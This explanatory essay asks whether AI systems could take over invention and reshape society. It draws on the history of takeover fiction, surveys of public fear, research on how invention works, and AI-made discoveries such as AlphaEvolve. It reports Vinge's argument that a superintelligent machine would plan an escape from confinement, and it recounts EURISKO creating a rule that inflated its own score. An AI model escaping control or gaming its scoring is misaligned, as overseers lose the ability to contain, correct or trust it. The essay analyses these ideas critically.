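# Could computers take over technological invention and reshape society for their own benefit?

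## What exactly is the fear, and where does it come from?

An AI takeover is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of decisions or resources that people cannot win back. An AI system is a trained model together with the software and tools through which it acts; popular talk calls it "the computer" or "the machine". In the popular version of the takeover, computers wake up, start inventing technology without human help, use it to make themselves more capable, and rebuild society to suit themselves. The story is older than the electronic computer, and it joins five claims:

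1. AI systems become conscious or form a will of their own.
2. They invent without people.
3. Their inventions improve the inventors, so that each generation of machines designs a more capable one.
4. The results remake society.
5. They remake it for the machines' benefit.

One of these can be true while another is false. A program that designs a working drug without a chemist has invented something, whether or not it is conscious, and a conscious machine might be a poor engineer. AI systems could speed up AI research for years while people still choose every project, which would be self-improvement without independent invention. Even a brilliant machine-made design may change nothing if regulators forbid it or nobody builds the factory to produce it. Society could also change radically for the benefit of the machines' owners rather than the machines themselves.

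The full story needs all five claims to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. But people could come to serious harm even if only two or three of the five were true. For example, an AI system with badly chosen aims and a great deal of power would be dangerous even if it felt nothing.

### From Butler to Vinge

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, put forward an early version of the idea in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants and animals, and in which usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He argued that people were building their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

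In Butler's letter, society comes to revolve around machines, but people do all the inventing and no machine rebels. The machines have no ambition or greed, and they treat people kindly because they need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. Until machines can reproduce by themselves, he wrote, they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". They gain supremacy gradually, as more people each day spend their lives tending them. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

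Butler brought in consciousness nine years later with his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He imagined a country that had destroyed most of its machines, and he quoted at length from the treatise that had persuaded its people to do so. The treatise's author concedes that machines have little consciousness now, but argues that a mollusc does not have much either and that machines have advanced enormously in a few hundred years. Other Victorians had similar thoughts. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the period, covers at least three authors who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines in the two decades after 1860.

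The Czech writer Karel Čapek added the revolt in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He wrote it in 1920, and it brought the word "robot" into English, according to Standard Ebooks' *R.U.R.* page. In the 1923 English version, a factory makes artificial workers out of a synthetic living substance and sells them by the thousand. These Robots are intelligent but have no feelings or desires until a scientist at the factory secretly alters some of them to be more human. One of the altered Robots then declares, "I want to be master over people", and a Robot organisation orders that all mankind be killed but that factories, railways and mines be spared.

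People in the play are in trouble well before that order. Robots have taken over the work, workmen in America have risen against them, and governments have bought Robot soldiers who massacre civilians on command. Births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and the governments and manufacturers want more Robots. The play shows job loss, misuse by people and rebellion by machines one after another, and these fears have been hard to separate ever since.

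The Robots also cannot invent. The heroine burns the manuscript that holds the formula for making them, and a year after their victory they are wearing out and cannot make replacements. They have dug a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, though nobody uses what they produce. They beg the last man alive to rediscover the formula, and one of them tells him, "The Robots can do anything that human beings show them." Čapek's machines have a will of their own but cannot discover anything new, and the story ends badly for both them and humans.

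In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He wrote that this might lead to utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. In his view, the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

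Three years later, Good (1962) pointed out that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, since the better one would replace it. Popular versions of the story tend to leave out this difficulty, that a machine's self-interest can work against the improvement of machines. Good suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

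Good made his best-known statement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outperform any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

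Most of the fear comes from that condition, which is easily left out. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends its quotation just before it. Good himself favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His argument does not require the machine to be conscious. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the only reason the passage gives is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The director Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and many people still picture the film's paranoid computer, HAL 9000.

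Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks that wake up along with their users. Such minds would drive progress, including the creation of still greater minds on a shorter timescale, leading to "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He borrowed the word "singularity" for the point at which old ways of predicting human affairs stop working, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

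Vinge added an argument that nobody could stop it. He complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences of his own argument, since a machine of that kind would be no more a tool of humankind than people are the tools of rabbits. Confining it would fail, he argued, because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people guarding it would have years of its own time to plan an escape. Building strict rules into it would make it weaker than machines without them, and competition would favour the less restricted machines. A government that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first.

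These are arguments by analogy, and Vinge offered no measurements to support them. He was also less certain than his admirers sometimes suggest. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence start from people, through closer links between brains and computers or through biology. He also described a future in which nobody manages to automate hardware design, so hardware stops improving, no superhuman intelligence emerges, and the runaway never happens.

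### How common the fear is

Pollsters have rarely asked about the parts of the story separately. The most useful attempt is *Scary Robots*, a study from the late 2010s, before chatbots were in wide use. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI were asked further questions. They saw eight statements about what AI might do, in random order, and said whether they had come across each one, how they felt about it on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and how likely they thought it was to come true.

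Three of the statements are about rebellion, replacement and weapons. The researchers chose the names in the table, and respondents did not see them. "Concerned" means one of the three lowest scores on the feeling scale, and "likely" means one of the three highest on the likelihood scale.

| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising: AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
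| Obsolescence: people might rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance: AI might strengthen our military power through smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |

Fear of more powerful computers was common, and only 16% of respondents rated that outcome unlikely. Slightly more people worried about being replaced. The gap widened when Cave and colleagues asked what would affect respondents personally within their lifetimes. Between 20% and 23% of each age group chose the statement about an uprising, while 33% to 40% chose the one about being replaced.

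The survey's wording limits what we can conclude. The uprising statement doesn't mention a will or a revolt, so someone who thinks of computers as very powerful tools could still agree with it. The obsolescence statement combines work and friendship, which Cave and colleagues acknowledge was an oversight. They also asked respondents to describe AI to a friend, and a quarter of the answers mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of them *The Terminator*, so the survey cannot show that films cause the fear, though that is plausible.

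In an earlier poll for the British Science Association, 36% of respondents believed that the development of AI threatens the long-term survival of humanity, and 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* reports that the poll drew more than 2,000 responses. The 36% could include people who expect terrorists to misuse AI as well as people who expect machines to revolt.

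The British have become more negative about AI since chatbots spread. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the UK government's tracker survey, found that a growing share of people expect AI to have a net negative effect on society, and that people commonly described it as "scary". Much of the newer worry is about work. In a King's College London survey, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, concern centred on jobs, particularly at entry level. One person in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest, which is a fear of what other people will do. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and more than half supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

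Even these figures may be too coarse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *How do people feel about AI* (2025), criticised research on public attitudes for typically treating AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses. All of this evidence is British, and attitudes differ between countries. It suggests that a large minority worries about machines gaining power over people, and that at least as many worry about losing their livelihoods to them. Nobody has measured how many people believe all five claims at once.

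### What an AI system is

Butler had steam engines in mind, and Čapek's Robots were closer to living bodies than to computers. Today's AI systems resemble neither. Each system is built around a model, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. The model turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word.

Engineers set those values through training rather than by hand. A training program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the values slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, such as code that passes its tests. Because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line, the model can surprise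 the people who trained it. It can also end up pursuing aims they did not intend, a fault researchers call misalignment.

All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the time they spend running. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers also need compute to run the finished model for users and to do experiments for building the next one. After training, a developer can run many copies of the same model at once. The model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so it does not get smarter by holding conversations. A substantially better model usually requires more training, which takes compute and better data or methods.

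An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. A person gives the agent a goal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. The model produces a command, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches a limit. Because an agent can work this way for hours without anyone approving the individual steps, the claims about inventing without people apply most plausibly to this kind of AI system.

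Invention is the making of a new device, method or design that works, and diffusion is its spread into use by firms, governments and households. The claims about machines that invent alone and improve themselves are about invention, while the claim that the results remake society is largely about diffusion. The two can happen at very different speeds. In *R.U.R.*, old Rossum discovers artificial living matter and spends ten years producing a man who lives for three days. His discovery changes the world only after a younger engineer has simplified the design to make it cheap, town councils have bought Robots to sweep the streets, and governments have ordered them for their armies.

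## How does invention actually happen?

Historians and economists who study invention say that inventors mostly combine existing things, rely on what many other people know, and nearly always fail many times first. Rivals often reach the same result at about the same time. This process is slower and involves more people than the one in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which treats machine design as something a clever enough mind does by thinking. Several writers have concluded that no single machine could take over invention, because no single mind has ever managed it.

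### Old parts in new combinations

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology is made by combining earlier ones, a process known as recombination. A jet engine contains a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Each of these has smaller parts that somebody had to invent, and the most basic parts exploit natural effects, such as the expansion of a hot gas. Once the engine works, other inventors can use it as a part.

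Inventions often combine knowledge from people who are unfamiliar with each other's fields. In an Oxford lecture, the science writer Matt Ridley (2020) said that the pill camera, which a patient swallows to photograph the gut, came out of a chat over a garden fence between a gastroenterologist and a designer of guided missiles.

Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on the premise that new ideas come from combining old ones. He compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross old varieties to get new ones. The number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of ideas. A set of *n* ideas makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500.

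As a made-up example, suppose a country starts with 100 ideas and can test 1,000 pairs a year, and that one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea. The country gains ten ideas a year, and each can pair with all the others.

| Year | Ideas | Possible pairs | Pairs tested so far | Pairs still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 4,950 |
| 10 | 200 | 19,900 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
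| 20 | 300 | 44,850 | 20,000 | 24,850 |
| 50 | 600 | 179,700 | 50,000 | 129,700 |

The backlog grows even though the laboratories never stop working. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn the many possible ideas into usable ones. An AI system that only proposed combinations would add to the backlog. One that was good at guessing which pairs to test would be much more useful. If one tested pair in fifty worked instead of one in a hundred, the country would gain twenty ideas a year, though it still could not gain more than its laboratories had time to check.

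Many possible combinations do not guarantee fast progress either, because very good ones are rare. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth*, a later model in the same tradition, treats each new combination as a draw from a lottery in which the biggest prizes are extremely scarce. The number of draws grows explosively as ideas accumulate, but each improvement on the best result so far takes far more draws than the last, so the economy grows at only a steady percentage rate.

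### Several inventors at once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, writes that Gray filed three hours earlier, but an essay by Brian Potter, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), says Bell was first by a few hours. Either way, the world would soon have had telephones without Bell.

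*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at roughly the same time. It argues that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any particular inventor. Kelly quotes one of its examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

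Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described the scientist who works in isolation as a figment, like the Robinson Crusoe of old-fashioned economics. Two years earlier, he had proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that several scientists make them independently, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. According to the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he still thought that one genius was equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists" with lesser talents.

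Wartime secrecy provided something close to an experiment in independent invention. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. According to Kelly, who drew on the physicist Spencer Weart's research, the teams used different notation and emphasised different factors, and only two of them built the formula into their experiments. Kelly concludes that the general idea was inevitable at that time, but its particular form and use were not.

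We cannot judge how common independent invention is from lists of coincidences, however, because nobody lists the inventions that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for proper counts. In a 1966 survey, 63% of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, about 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02% of the some 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

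Clancy then asked what would happen if one researcher gave up on an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. He admits the calculation is rough, since it assumes all ideas are alike and the yearly chance never changes. Ideas that look important in advance attract many more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that an idea is still unpublished after twenty years drops to 12%.

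Ogburn and Thomas were therefore right about the famous inventions but probably wrong about most others. In a crowded field, a machine inventor would mainly find things slightly sooner than people who were about to find them anyway. It could make more difference with ideas that nobody expects to matter, where a missed discovery can stay missed for decades.

### Trial and error: the Wright brothers

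Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had a large grant from the US government to build an aeroplane. In December 1903 his machine took off from the roof of a houseboat on the Potomac River and dropped into the water. Days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle mechanics from Dayton, Ohio, flew from a beach in North Carolina. Ridley thinks the Wrights succeeded because they asked everyone and tested everything, whereas Langley worked in secret and thought he knew the answer.

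The Wright brothers began by reading. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for its papers on flight and a list of other works. The next year he began a long correspondence with Octave Chanute, an engineer in Chicago who was in touch with almost everyone working on flight. Through Chanute, the brothers learned what others had found about gliders, kites and wing shapes, including the box kites of Lawrence Hargrave in Australia.

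They also started with control, before they had an engine. In 1899 they flew a kite whose wings twisted when the flyer pulled on cords, to see whether twisting would keep an aircraft level. It did, so they built a glider in 1900 and a bigger one in 1901. The 1901 glider gave only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables.

The brothers then built a small wind tunnel in Dayton and measured the lift of up to 200 miniature wings. The glider they designed from their own measurements in 1902 had the lift they expected, but it sometimes slid sideways out of a turn and hit the sand. They replaced its fixed tail with a movable rudder and made hundreds of glides that autumn, until they could steer reliably.

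The Wrights added power only after this. They could not buy an engine light enough, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one. They found no usable theory of propellers either, so they treated a propeller as a wing that spins and designed it from the wind tunnel figures. On 14 December 1903 the machine stalled just after take-off and came down hard. They repaired it, and on 17 December they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

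Ridley's contrast is slightly oversimplified. Langley had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896, so he hardly started from nothing, and his engine was much more powerful than the Wrights'. But he went from models to a piloted aircraft without first learning to fly gliders. A cleverer pair than the Wrights might have suspected sooner that the published tables were wrong, but they would still have had to measure the wings to get the right numbers.

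Thomas Edison also worked by trial and error, testing about 6,000 plant materials, by Ridley's count, before he chose Japanese bamboo for the filament of his light bulb. Trial and error can succeed even without a theory. People used inoculation against smallpox for generations before anyone could explain why it worked. In the early eighteenth century, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu brought the practice to Britain from Constantinople, and an enslaved African man in Boston taught it to the preacher Cotton Mather.

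### What inventors cannot write down

Published results contain only part of what an inventor knows. Some of the rest is tacit knowledge, know-how that people have but cannot fully write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they stay upright, and a beginner cannot learn it from a manual. People usually pick up tacit knowledge by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

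In the 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins showed how much this matters even in physics. He studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The design had already been published, but none of the laboratories got a laser working from the papers alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and even contact did not guarantee success. The papers left out some details that mattered, such as the length of an electrical lead, because the original builders had not realised they were important.

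A model trained only on text will lack knowledge that was never written down. This is a real obstacle, but it may be smaller than it looks, because a model can learn a skill from examples without anyone putting it into words. Computers learned to recognise faces this way, although people cannot say exactly how they do it themselves. Tacit knowledge is hardest for an AI system to acquire where nobody has recorded examples, as with the hand movements of someone adjusting a laser.

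### The collective brain

Ridley retells a 1958 essay by Leonard Read, written from the point of view of a pencil, which claims that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The logger and the factory worker cannot do each other's jobs, and both drink coffee that somebody else grew. Making a pencil takes the combined knowledge of thousands of people, perhaps millions.

The best-known name for this idea, the "collective brain", comes from Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich's *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later paper on the same theory, compares inventors to neurons because a society doesn't need any specific person to produce an innovation, just as a brain doesn't need any specific neuron to produce a thought. How fast a society innovates depends on how well people are connected, how accurately they learn from each other,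 and how much their ideas and practices differ.

Henrich had earlier tried to quantify the effect of population in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians were using about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more. Part of the difference probably arose because Tasmanians stopped making tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none after about 3,500 years ago.

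In Henrich's model, *N* people learn a skill such as making nets, and each of them tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most fall short. The quantity α measures how far short a typical learner falls, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy. The quantity β measures how much the results vary, because luck and experiment allow a few learners to do better than their teacher. If those results follow a particular bell-like curve with a long upper tail, which Henrich assumed, the average skill changes in each generation as follows:

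**change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)**

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Poor copying sets the group back by α every generation. The rest of the formula is the benefit of having many learners, because the best learner in a large group is likely to be better than the best in a small one, and everyone in the next generation copies that person.

Skill holds steady when the loss and the gain cancel, at ln *N* = α/β − 0.577. If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,670 people. A group of 4,000 then improves by about 0.87β per generation, while a group of 800 loses about 0.74β and makes cruder nets each time. For a somewhat harder skill, with α nine times β, the threshold rises to about 4,550 people. A shrinking population can therefore lose its most complicated crafts while keeping or improving its simple ones.

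Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this account in 2016, arguing that the link between population size and skill depends on people seeking out and copying the best practitioner. If people learn from their parents or follow the majority instead, the link disappears. They also cited studies of real toolkits that had found no significant relationship with population size.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction *p* of the time, the formula becomes *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays at 1,670 unless *p* is zero. They also argued that *N* should be the number of people who share information, which may be much larger than the population of one tribe.

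The field evidence is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex tools. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes another assessment by Collard's group, in which more than two-thirds of the tests so far had failed to support the hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

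There is also a theoretical difficulty. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) modelled people who know only a realistic number of others, and found that the size of these personal networks and the rate of copying errors usually matter more than the total population.

So the figure of 1,670 illustrates a mechanism and does not measure anything about Tasmania, whose history may have another explanation. There is better support for the broader claim that a group can build up and keep skills that none of its members could have worked out alone. Henrich and colleagues point to several laboratory experiments in which a group's size and internal connections affected how much skill it accumulated.

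### Can one machine replace a civilisation?

Three well-known essays use this account of invention to argue against the idea of a runaway machine. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly criticized "thinkism", his term for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by itself. He argued that a machine would have to wait for experiments however fast it thought, because cells and materials change at their own speed.

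François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* the same year. He argued that most of what we call human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without them would achieve very little. In his view, no individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves, and if superhuman AI ever comes, civilisation as a whole will have built it. He added that science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps growing.

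The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He saw no evidence that even a brilliant person can keep raising their own intelligence, as Good expected a machine to do. He thought only human civilisation had bootstrapped itself in a somewhat similar way, through huge numbers of people each adding a little and passing it on.

Together, the essays suggest that no AI system can take over invention, because no single mind invents alone and an AI system is a single mind. History supports the claim that nobody invents alone, provided we do not exaggerate it. The Wrights needed Chanute's network, but everyone else in the network had the same information and did not fly, so individual ability clearly matters too. The claim that an AI system is a single mind is weaker.

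### A crowd of copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of AI, replied to Chollet in 2017. He argued that culture cannot explain everything, because human brains do better than those of other primates across an enormous range of settings, including the Moon, for which evolution had not prepared them. Books are useless to a chimpanzee, and a better brain than ours might get more out of them than we do.

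An AI system's training text also contains much of what people have recorded, including the results of many failed experiments, so the system does not have to build a civilisation before it can start inventing. Chollet's point that a human baby would achieve little in the wilderness does not count against a system that starts with this knowledge.

An AI system doesn't have to work alone, either. Thousands of copies of one model can work on the same problem, and each can immediately read what the others write down. If Merton is right that one genius equals an array of lesser scientists, then a large enough array can stand in for a genius, and software makes such arrays easy to create.

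The economist Robin Hanson worked out what such a society might look like in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagined that engineers would learn to scan human brains and run them as software, and that firms would then copy the best workers in vast numbers. He expected most of these copies to descend from fewer than a thousand people, and the economy to double in size within weeks or months. Hanson has also argued with Yudkowsky for years over whether one system could overtake everyone else. He thinks useful innovations are numerous, mostly small, and spread among many competitors. The copied minds in his book take over most of the work, but there are many of them, and they trade and compete with one another.

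Henrich's model suggests where copies of a program would be strong and where they would be weak, though it was not designed for software. Copying a file loses nothing, so α is zero. The number of learners can be enormous, and each can be in contact with all the others. Those are big advantages if Baldini is right that networks and copying errors matter most. But a perfect copy is never better than the original, so β is also zero. With both at zero, the formula gives no change in skill, whether there are ten copies or ten million. To improve, the copies have to try different things and find out which ones work.

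The main counter-reply is that copies of a model share the same blind spots. Suppose one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. If 500 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If they all succeed or fail together, because the same model makes the same mistake each time, the chance is still 1%.

Human research provides good evidence that separation and difference can be productive. Clancy describes how scientists on the two sides of the First World War drifted on to different topics when they stopped sharing journals and conferences. Soviet and American mathematics also grew apart during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. *Greater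 than the sum of its parts?* models the same process in earlier societies, where populations that have developed separately come into contact, combine what they know, and produce innovations that neither had before.

It is hard to say in advance how serious the blind spots would be. Two copies of a model can give different answers, since developers usually build some randomness into the output and can give each copy different information. Developers can also combine models from several companies, although models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes. Human researchers share blind spots too. Like others before them, the Wrights trusted the published figures on lift until their own glider showed that the figures were wrong.

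An experiment exposed the mistake, and a group of AI systems with access to experiments could correct its shared errors in the same way. The argument from collective invention is therefore strong against an isolated machine that tries to invent by thought alone, and much weaker against a large and varied population of AI systems that can read the human record, share results and test their ideas. Nothing in the history of invention shows that only people can do this work. But in the imaginary country with 100 ideas, even such a population could invent no more each year than the laboratories could check.

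## What have computers invented so far, and how much of it was their own work?

Computer programs have produced original designs and results since the 1970s, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades. To see how much of this was the computers' own work, it helps to divide an invention into five steps:

1. choosing the problem
2. proposing candidate solutions
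3. testing them
4. judging which results matter
5. putting them to use

The Wright brothers carried out all five steps themselves, from deciding to solve control first to flying the finished machine. A program that takes over the second and third steps may save its users years, but they still have to do the other three. Most of the results from 2026 are mathematical proofs, which are not inventions in the ordinary sense, but producing one involves the same steps. Who counts as an inventor in patent law is a separate question.

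### Programs before language models

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, finished a program called AM in 1976. He gave it about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for finding new ones. AM kept a list of possible tasks and worked on the one it rated most interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, and AM could not prove anything.

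AM is unusual because it chose its own problems. But Lenat wrote the rules that decided what was interesting, and he watched the runs and named the concepts he recognised. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account credited the program with more than its code could do. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown partly explained AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a short program often produces another meaningful idea.

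Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national wargame tournament. After many simulated battles it settled on a swarm of small, slow, heavily armoured ships, and Lenat won. About every twelve hours of running time, he had reviewed the program's output and removed the rules he thought were bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. The program also produced a rule that earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other useful rules. Any program that works towards a score can similarly exploit faults in the scoring.

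NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006, carried antennas that a computer program had designed. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote software that bent a simulated wire in random ways, calculated how well each shape would send and receive radio signals, and made new variations on the best ones. The final design looked like a bent paper clip. Engineers set the requirements, built the antenna and measured it in a test chamber before it flew. When the mission's planned orbit changed, they altered the requirements, ran the program again and had a new antenna in about a month.

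### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, follows a similar cycle to the antenna program. The main difference is that a language model makes the changes. Random changes to computer code nearly always break it, whereas a model trained on a great deal of code can suggest changes that have a reasonable chance of working. AlphaEvolve goes through these steps:

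1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its store and shows it to the language model, along with others that scored well.
3. The model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the best programs, and some that differ from them, so that the search does not get stuck on one approach.
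6. The cycle starts again from the second step.

In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that reduced this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because a large matrix can be repeatedly split into 4×4 grids of smaller ones. For a matrix with about a million rows, which can be split ten times, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the algebra. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues reworked it into a version that does not need complex numbers.

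Google also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, reported that it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. They also reported that it cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, a small example of AI helping to build AI. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, which come from the company itself.

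Later in 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), it rediscovered the best known answers to most of them and improved on some. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told the newspaper that the answers are easy to check because they come as code. Even if eight out of ten are wrong, he said, the other two can start new research.

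AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator to select which programs to keep. For a job schedule, people can write an evaluator that counts idle machines. Nobody knows how to write one that reliably scores whether a scientific theory is illuminating, and no program can determine whether a new drug is safe unless somebody gives the drug to patients.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he thought the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

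On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. This power is so small that multiplying the number of points by 10¹⁰⁰ would multiply the number of pairs per point by only about 25. But the conjecture ruled out every fixed power, so even this one refutes it.

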